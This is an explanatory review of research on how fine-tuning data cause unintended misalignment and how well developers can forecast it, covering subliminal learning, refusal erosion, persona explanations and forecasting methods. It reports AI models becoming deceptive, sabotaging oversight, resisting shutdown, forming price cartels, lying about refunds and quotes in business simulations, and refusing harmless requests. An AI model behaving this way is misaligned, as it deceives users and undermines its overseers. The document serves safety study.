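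Few developers would deliberately reward wrong answers, but they may accidentally reward cheating, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in a model that learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, that model was misaligned only in some contexts after later training on human preferences. So narrow training can have broad effects even when trainers don't supply the answers. How broad the effects are seems to depend on what the trainers reward and on which tests they run afterwards.

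### Outdated bird names and lists of numbers

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change behaviour broadly. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. A developer who read the whole training set would have found only bird names.

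Reading the training examples is even less help in predicting the effects of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes experiments first reported in 2025. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

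Students trained on a teacher's numbers could also pick up its misalignment. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, about 10 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The rate on ordinary questions may be lower, because the researchers added a formatting instruction to the test questions to make them more like the training prompts. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and looked harmless. About 8 per cent of that student's answers were misaligned.

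The trait passes on reliably only if teacher and student start from the same model, or from two that behave very similarly. For example, numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did influence each other. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden reference to owls, since any capable model would be expected to pick it up. The numbers also had no effect when the team put them in a model's prompt instead of training on them.

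Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition. For a student that minimises its squared error against the teacher's outputs, the argument is short. Let both models start with the same parameters, and let t be the small step that training on the trait makes in the teacher's parameters. Let J be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on the unrelated data respond to small changes in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. To reduce this difference, the student takes a step s = ηJᵀJt, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

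t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and nearly always points partly along it. The student therefore gets slightly better at whatever the teacher was trained to do, even if the data are unrelated to it. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the matrix J then differs between them.

The theorem covers one small training step and gives its direction but not its size, so it can't be used to predict how strongly a trait will pass on. In the open-weight models, some animal preferences did not pass on at all, and nobody knows why. Developers need to know which model wrote their machine-written examples and how that model behaved, because inspecting the examples is not enough.

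### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Ordinary instruction data can also undo part of a model's safety training. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday requests and helpful responses. They sent each model directly harmful requests and measured how often it gave a harmful answer. The last column shows the result of fine-tuning without the fifth of the examples that their method rated riskiest.

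| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 10,000 examples | With the riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

The three models refused about equally often at the start, so their initial refusal rates did not predict that the same kind of training would do far more damage to two of them. Llama 3 was not generally robust, because training on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised its rate of harmful answers to 79 per cent. The amount of data was an equally poor predictor. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 36.75 per cent of the requests after training on only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, more than after training on 10,000.

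Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activations after fine-tuning, which suggests that the models could still recognise a harmful request. Fine-tuning had changed a separate direction in the activations, associated with complying rather than refusing. Nearly all of Alpaca's examples show an assistant doing as the user asks, and training on them apparently made the models more compliant in general. Examples with open-ended questions and long answers tended to weaken refusals the most.

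This erosion differs from emergent misalignment. A model with weakened refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while a misaligned one may suggest a crime to someone who only says they are bored. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents is probably more likely to see erosion than emergent misalignment.

### Choosing among personas learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, have proposed an explanation for emergent misalignment called the persona selection model. To predict text by many different people and fictional characters, a language model has to learn how each kind of character talks and behaves. They call these learned characters personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character the assistant is, roughly as in Bayes'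 rule:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(example | persona)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a 99 per cent probability to a helpful persona and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The helpful persona would slip a security flaw into code 1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. Training on one flawed example raises the malicious persona's probability to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. If the user had asked for the flaw, both personas would be about equally likely to supply it, so the malicious persona's probability would stay near 1 per cent. This is why the educational control could turn out so differently from the original experiment. The bird names fit the same pattern, because a writer who uses them probably lived in the nineteenth century.

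Measurements inside models support this explanation. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the thousand whose activation had increased most in misaligned versions, then tested which ones could change the model's behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Its activation also rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of a training set was bad, even though the ordinary test still detected no misaligned answers at that level.

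Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the features the team had selected as plausible worked, and those that had changed most during fine-tuning did not have the strongest effects. Strengthening a feature shows only that it can cause misalignment, and fine-tuning may cause it partly in other ways.

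Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its personas apart. They asked models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings for 19 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so for 73 per cent, and its answers as the same character became less consistent. But the share of extreme ratings rose after fine-tuning on secure code too, to 48 per cent, so fine-tuning of any kind seems to account for much of the change.

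The persona selection model explains results better than it predicts them. A flawed answer might come from someone malicious, sarcastic or incompetent, and the theory doesn't let us predict which of them a given training set will select. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers, and they expect that much heavier post-training could make it less accurate.

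### Ordinary generalisation by similarity

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the spread of misalignment can be explained without a change in the model's character. Any training affects responses to prompts like the training prompts more than responses to other prompts, and they propose that misalignment spreads in the same way.

To measure similarity, they ran each training prompt through the model before fine-tuning, recorded the activations at one layer, and averaged them to get a central point c. The distance of a test prompt with activations a is

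d = 1 − (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the centre were (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) would have a distance of 0.04 and one at (5, 0) would have 0.4.

The team fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. It then tested them on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and had GPT-5.4 score each answer for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

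The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code while keeping its content, and made similar changes to other datasets, including turning insecure code into advice. Training on the code versions produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than training on the advice versions, which would reduce a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers to 9.5 per cent. The standard test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks, so this result would be expected if the effect depends on how similar the test questions are to the training data.

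The researchers calculated the correlation for many layers and reported the best one for each model, which they could identify only after seeing the results. They showed that the correlation was negative across many layers, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the relationship, but −0.73 is probably too optimistic as a forecast for a new model. GPT-5.4's scores are also rough. When people rated 200 of the answers, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with the model's.

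The team also calculated the correlation on groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Averaging over a group removes much of the variation between single prompts, so distance must predict any single answer less well. For a rough comparison, Zhang and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and the predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

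Distance hardly predicted how the evilness score changed between different wordings of the same question, even though adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt could change the score by more than 50 points. A more elaborate measure, which Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores, did moderately well. It requires training and testing the misaligned model first, so it can't help people decide whether to train on a dataset.

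### What would decide between the explanations

Li and colleagues tried to rule out the persona account by instructing ordinary models to be evil. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil persona, fine-tuned models should behave like instructed ones. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.08 in four instructed models and −0.75 in fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the instructed models differed widely. Olmo 3.1's correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while Gemma 3's was strongly positive with the instruction. The experiment is good evidence against a complete switch of character that applies equally everywhere, but it doesn't exclude a persona that appears mainly in certain contexts, as the work on conditional misalignment suggests it does.

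The triggers for conditional misalignment are also hard for the persona account to explain. If a model had learned what the added permission implies about the assistant's character, a prompt with the opposite meaning should not have set off the bad behaviour. It did, which suggests that similar wording was the trigger. But similarity alone can't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis, or why training on old bird names should change a model's answer about the number of American states. Neither explanation fits subliminal learning well, because readers can't see a character in the numbers, and the numbers have little in common with a question about favourite animals.

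A direct test would keep the prompts the same and change only the character that the answers imply. Researchers could write three sets of wrong medical answers to the same questions, one malicious, one sarcastic and one well-meaning but ignorant, with errors of equal severity. The distance from the training prompts to any test question would be the same for all three. If the three resulting models went wrong to the same extent and in the same way, that would be strong evidence against the persona account. If the model trained on the well-meaning answers showed only ignorance, distance alone would clearly not explain the results.

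The toxic persona feature allows a second test. Researchers could measure how active the feature is in a fine-tuned model on prompts that vary in their similarity to the training data. They would choose the layer and the prompts in advance and have people score the answers. If the feature is active only on similar prompts, and weakening it there removes the misalignment, the two accounts describe parts of one process, in which similarity determines where a persona appears. If the misalignment fades as prompts become less similar but the feature stays equally strong, the feature can't be what controls the misalignment.

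## Tests of whether side effects can be forecast from the training data

Developers would like to know the side effects of a fine-tuning set before paying for the training run. In 2026 several teams tested whether people, language models or measurements of the model before fine-tuning can predict them. Earlier examples of side effects, such as the outdated bird names, were too few for a proper test, because researchers had built each one by hand or found it by accident.

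### Asking people and models to read the data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, assembled 6,575 training sets with known side effects, each with about 150 prompts and responses. They used an automated search that generated many candidate sets and kept those that made a small model show a chosen behaviour more often. The eight behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were still the nineteenth century. Many of the sets look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

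The team then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read nine sets each and guess which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. One of the nine was an attention check that openly displayed the behaviour, and the team excluded the four researchers who got it wrong. That left 21 researchers and 168 guesses about 64 sets.

The team originally planned to count a guess as right only if it named the behaviour the search had targeted. After the study, they found that many sets caused several of the eight behaviours, so they decided to accept any behaviour that the set had caused. The table shows both ways of scoring.

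| A guess is right if it names | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the set causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| The behaviour the search was aiming for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first way of scoring rewards forecasters who name a common behaviour. About 67 per cent of the 64 sets made the model resist shutdown more often, perhaps because fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which accounted for most of its other correct answers. A forecaster who always gave that answer, without reading any data, would have been right about 67 per cent of the time and beaten the researchers. The stricter scoring better measures what a forecaster learned from the data, although it counts some true forecasts as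 wrong. It also shows a wider gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the researchers.

The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set and usually looked at just ten examples, so a professional audit would be more thorough. But Ye and colleagues also found that the researchers did worst on the most realistic data. Among sets about equally hard for language models, the researchers scored 22 points above chance on the least natural-looking and only 7 points above on the most natural-looking. They had some sense of when they were guessing, since their more confident answers were right more often.

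Both the people and the model had an easier task than a developer would, because they knew each set had a side effect and could choose from a list. The team also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each set in the collection and name four possible side effects without a list. For 19 per cent of the sets, none of the four matched the actual side effect. Larger models were not always better at forecasting.

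The search had used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the side effects might have been peculiar to that model. To check, the team fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every set. For 72 per cent of the sets, the behaviour became more common in all five. This suggests that the side effects depend largely on the data, so trying to forecast them from the data is reasonable. The most surprising sets, where three versions of GPT-5.6 had all failed to pick the behaviour from the list, affected all five models 53 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for sets whose effect they had predicted. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

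### Simulating the training inside the untrained model

A model's activations may reflect patterns in the data that no reader would notice. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use activations to forecast subliminal learning. They prepared training sets that would give a model a preference for pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York, and had people and language models remove every example visibly connected to the subject. A keyword search and GPT-4o then found nothing suspicious in the remaining examples.

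The forecasting method has four steps:

1. Run the untrained model on each of the n training examples and record its activations at the last token, hᵢ, in every layer.
2. Average them to get h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
3. Ask the same model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and replace its activations a in each layer with a + αh, where α sets the strength of the change.
4. Sample many answers and count how often the model names a panda.

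If a layer had only two activations, with a = (2, 1), h = (0.5, −0.5) and α = 2, the model would continue its calculation from (3, 0). The parameters never change, so the procedure is much faster than training. For Qwen3-14B it took about 450 seconds on one processor, while fine-tuning on the panda data took 2,519 seconds. The rationale is that a faint association with pandas should survive the averaging and influence the answer if many examples share it.

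The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the preferred item.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction but far too low. The method forecast an increase of 12.4 percentage points for pandas, where the actual increase was 16.6, and 12.6 points for Reagan, where it was 89. A developer who relied on these forecasts would have had no reason to worry more about the Reagan data than the panda data, even though the Reagan data affected almost all of the model's answers.

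For New York, the forecast rose but the actual figure fell sharply. Training on ordinary data with no hidden preference also reduced the figure, to 0.8 per cent, so fine-tuning itself seems to have removed the model's original preference for the city. Adding an average to the activations doesn't reproduce that kind of change.

Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer would have to choose α without knowing the correct forecast. A larger α could not have fixed the Reagan forecast, because the model began to write repetitive nonsense at about α = 3.

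The choice of α also mattered when the team forecast how often a model would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions. The rate was 40.75 per cent before training. It rose to 44.85 per cent after training on instructions that never mentioned safety, and to 41.85 per cent after training on instructions that did. The published forecasts, which used α = 2, were 52.1 and 47.25 per cent. With α = 1 they would have been 46.9 and 43.25 per cent, closer to the measured rates. The forecasts ranked the two datasets correctly with either value of α, so the method may be more useful for comparing datasets than for forecasting a rate.

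All the examples in each preference set came from the same biased source. The researchers expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones, as they probably would be in practice.

### Screening the data for chosen traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a related way to screen data, using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty. Researchers find it by averaging the activations for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that don't. They can then run a training set through the untrained model and measure how far its activations lie in that direction compared with a control set:

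score = (h_data − h_control) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and each h is an average over a dataset. If v is (0.6, 0.8), a dataset with an average of (2, 1) and a control with an average of (1, 1) differ by 0.6 along the vector. A high score for dishonesty suggests that training may make the model more dishonest.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the screen on data that are false but otherwise harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. After training on the mildest mathematics errors, the model gave misaligned answers to 4 per cent of unrelated questions. After training on the worst, it did so for more than 60 per cent. Persona vectors could have helped people anticipate this, because within each subject the data's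 scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, measured before training, rose with the level of error.

The probability that the model assigned to the wrong answers before training also helped predict misalignment. The lower that probability, the more misaligned the model became after training on those answers. In each of the four subjects, the correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and 0.7 on another.

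The screen did worse in a second experiment, which was closer to the way developers update a model's knowledge. The team took 12 facts that the model knew and made two training sets for each, both teaching the same false version. For the first, they had a model write the answers under instructions to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, the instructions described a world in which it was true. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

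The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The persona vectors distinguished both false versions from a true one but gave the two false versions similar scores, so they could detect the falsehood but not predict how much misalignment it would cause. Filters that read the text performed worse. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any of the false sets, and GPT-4o at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged at least 76 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

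Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the damage tracked much more closely with how strongly the model still represented the true fact while stating the false one. But they measured this after training, when a developer could simply test the model for misalignment. Persona vectors are also limited because someone has to choose the traits in advance. A screen for dishonesty and seven other traits would not have tested for a belief that the United States has 38 states.

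### Reading a forecast from pairs of responses

Preference tuning gives forecasters more information, because training encourages whatever distinguishes the better response from the worse one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used these differences to forecast the effects of Dolci, the preference data that the Allen Institute released with Olmo 3.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in both responses of every pair, and grouped those that tended to occur together. A feature counts as +1 for a pair if it appears only in the better response, −1 if it appears only in the worse one, and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a group of similar pairs is

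Δ = average inside the group − average over all other pairs

Suppose that in 100 pairs of responses to dangerous requests, only the worse response refuses in 40 pairs and only the better one refuses in 10. The average is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.30. If the average in the rest of the data is +0.05, Δ is −0.35, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its responses before and after. The forecasts for whole groups of features explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much those features changed (R² = 0.9). The team used a second method to look for changes confined to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. Those forecasts explained 58 per cent of the variation.

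Some of the forecasts were useful warnings. The analysis showed that Dolci contained examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused harmful requests less often after training. It also became more sycophantic about physics and added more web links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. The team tried to prevent four such narrow habits, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the links.

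An R² of 0.9 is much better than any other result in this area, but the task was easier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, with the same features they had used for the forecast. The habits they found were visible in the training pairs once someone knew where to look. They did not test whether the method could forecast changes on subjects that the data never mention. Emergent misalignment is hard to anticipate because it involves such changes.

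### Combining several warning signs

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest direct test of whether forecasters can anticipate misalignment. For each of more than 5,000 questions, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

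The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasters had not seen. The misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of these cases. The table gives each forecaster's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case with an increase above a randomly chosen case without one.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that is to be trained | 0.448 |
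| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models | 0.653 |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with four extra signals | 0.785 |
| A simple formula that combines the four signals | 0.801 |

Leading models did badly when simply shown 100 training examples and asked for a probability. They had to judge whether a side effect would occur at all and be large enough to count. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in the study by Ye and colleagues, probably because it already knew that a side effect existed and only had to say which one.

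Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. The first signal is how often the misbehaviour had increased in earlier training runs, since some kinds appear much more readily than others. For the second, GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns, and a language model then rates how consistently the data push towards the misbehaviour in question. The third is the highest such rating for any of the 16 kinds, which shows whether the data push towards bad behaviour in general. The fourth is how often the model misbehaves before training. A logistic regression, fitted to the results for weaker models, turns the four numbers into a probability:

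p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Each s is a signal, and each w is a weight learned from earlier runs. Of the two ratings of the data, the formula relied almost entirely on the general one. This agrees with the finding that narrow training can have broad effects, because a dataset that strongly encourages one kind of misbehaviour may also lead to others.

The formula's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Answering 22 per cent every time, which was the overall rate, would give an error of about 0.172, so reading the data removed roughly a fifth of the error. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same signals, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant answer, with an error of 0.206.

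The team then used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set that had passed OpenAI's content filter. A classifier that had access to the forecasts removed the examples it classified as risky. On multiple-choice questions, misbehaviour rose less in all four models trained on the cleaned data than in models trained on the full set. Results were mixed when the cleaning was compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the full set, a difference within the margin of error.

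The forecasts are also based on multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does in a long conversation. Every dataset had about 1,000 examples and was used for supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for larger datasets or reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting the intended result

Developers can forecast the intended result of fine-tuning much more accurately than its side effects. For *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different data and settings, and trained a program to predict each finished model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The program uses 14 measurements of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and 10 from a trial run of 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss falls.

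On 370 runs that the program had not seen, 95.1 per cent of its predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true score. A developer who had gone ahead only with runs predicted to reach 55 per cent would have carried out 36 per cent of the runs, including 94.5 per cent of those that actually reached it. The predictions can also help repair a run. In one case the program flagged unstable training and a high share of duplicates, and correcting these raised the score from 20.2 to 48.7 per cent.

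Without the trial run, using only measurements of the dataset, just 49.3 per cent of the predictions were within 3 points. The program also needs many earlier runs of the same model. When the team built versions for two other models from 400 and 450 runs, about 74 per cent of the predictions were within 3 points.

MMLU scores are easier to predict than side effects because the developer chooses the test in advance and every past run provides another example to learn from. Luo and colleagues warn that their program is not a safety filter.

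### How much warning a developer can get

The best general forecaster of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues' formula, was right 69.7 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of cases with and without an increase in misbehaviour. Increases are less common in ordinary use, so a larger share of its warnings would be false. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour, of which 220 will show an increase, and the formula is right about 70 per cent of the time both for those 220 and for the other 780. It would correctly flag 154 combinations and wrongly flag 234. About 40 per cent of its warnings would be correct, compared with 22 per cent if the developer picked combinations at random, and it would miss 66 increases.

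That is enough to decide which datasets to examine first, but a developer could not safely approve a dataset just because no warning appeared. The forecasts are most dependable for preference data and for habits that the examples display. They are least dependable when the data looks ordinary and its side effects appear in another subject, which is the case in which developers most need help. Almost all the methods also require someone to name the behaviour to be forecast. Chen and colleagues suggest using their general rating to warn of misbehaviour that nobody has named, but they have not yet tested this.

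A next step that takes little compute is to fine-tune a small model on the data and test it. Of the sets that Ye and colleagues found to affect their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 82 per cent also affected a model eight times as large. A positive result in a small model is therefore a serious warning. A negative result is less informative, because the team tested the larger model only on sets that had affected the small one, and nobody knows how many of the discarded sets would have changed a larger model.

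## Unexpected behaviour in released models and its causes in training

The forecasting studies used training sets that researchers had built or collected for the purpose. Developers also find side effects in the models they release, and occasionally trace one to a particular part of the training and publish the result.

### Business training that made a model less honest

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 training meant to improve its business skills and its resistance to other AI agents that try to exploit it. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and did not use it for the next model, Opus 4.8.

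The change was visible in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, had seen Opus 4.7 and two other recent Claude models form price cartels, lie about paying refunds and use their control of a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and said it had found no cases of the other behaviours.

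Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The table gives the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
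|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the weaker results to scams and poor negotiating, but the missing training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. The simulation therefore had to condense the model's record of earlier events more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result. The smaller gap at the High setting is a better measure of the effect of removing the training.

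The improvement in honesty could also have several causes. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor in other work, such as reporting flaws in code, and Anthropic had changed more than one thing between the two models. It is also unclear whether its better conduct in the shop was a matter of principle. When it declined to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

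Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the change whether the business training used demonstrations or rewards, though it mentions "training environments", a phrase that usually refers to reinforcement learning. It also doesn't say how much of this training there was, what counted as success or how it established the link with dishonesty. Its general description of the training data mentions a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text written by other models. Anthropic used almost the same words two months later for Claude Opus 5. Nobody could have predicted the lying or the gullibility from such a description.

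Anthropic said that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Some of the old behaviour soon returned. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June, told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist. In other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with other agents, although Anthropic's own behavioural audit had rated it the company's most aligned model. Andon Labs tests these models from outside Anthropic, so its results can't show whether a new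 round of business training caused the behaviour to return.

### A model that denies correct sums

If someone asks Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the model does this for most small sums. They then asked about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The table shows a selection.

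| Question | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? (just checking) | 85% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

The model can clearly do the sum, but the researchers could not find a rule that separates the wordings it answers correctly from those it doesn't. Someone who had tested only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

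Their explanation starts with how developers assemble post-training data, combining many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. If the prompts in one chunk share a style or a phrase, the model may treat that feature as the signal for the behaviour, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. The examples of correcting users teach the model that it should sometimes contradict people, but they rarely include cases where it shouldn't.

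Other models made similar mistakes, giving responses that would have suited some other prompt. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher", and warned that it was probably illegal.

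### How SURF searches for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program called SURF, which needs only the ability to send a model prompts. The researchers describe a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and SURF looks for prompts that produce it:

1. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features from a long list, such as "is about cars" or "asks for a yes or no".
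2. The model under test answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it.
4. It writes new prompts, choosing features in proportion to their weights, and repeats the process.

For example, a feature that appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160. SURF will choose it twice as often as a feature that appears in one prompt with a score of 80.

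Finally, the researchers took 75 of the top results for each model and each fault and counted how many actually showed the fault.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
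| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages are shares of search results and are far higher than the failure rates people would see in ordinary use. A typical search generated 360 prompts a round for up to 20 rounds, and the team ran about 15 searches in parallel, for a total of up to 108,000 prompts. A model that failed on only 75 of them (0.07 per cent) could still score 100 per cent in the table.

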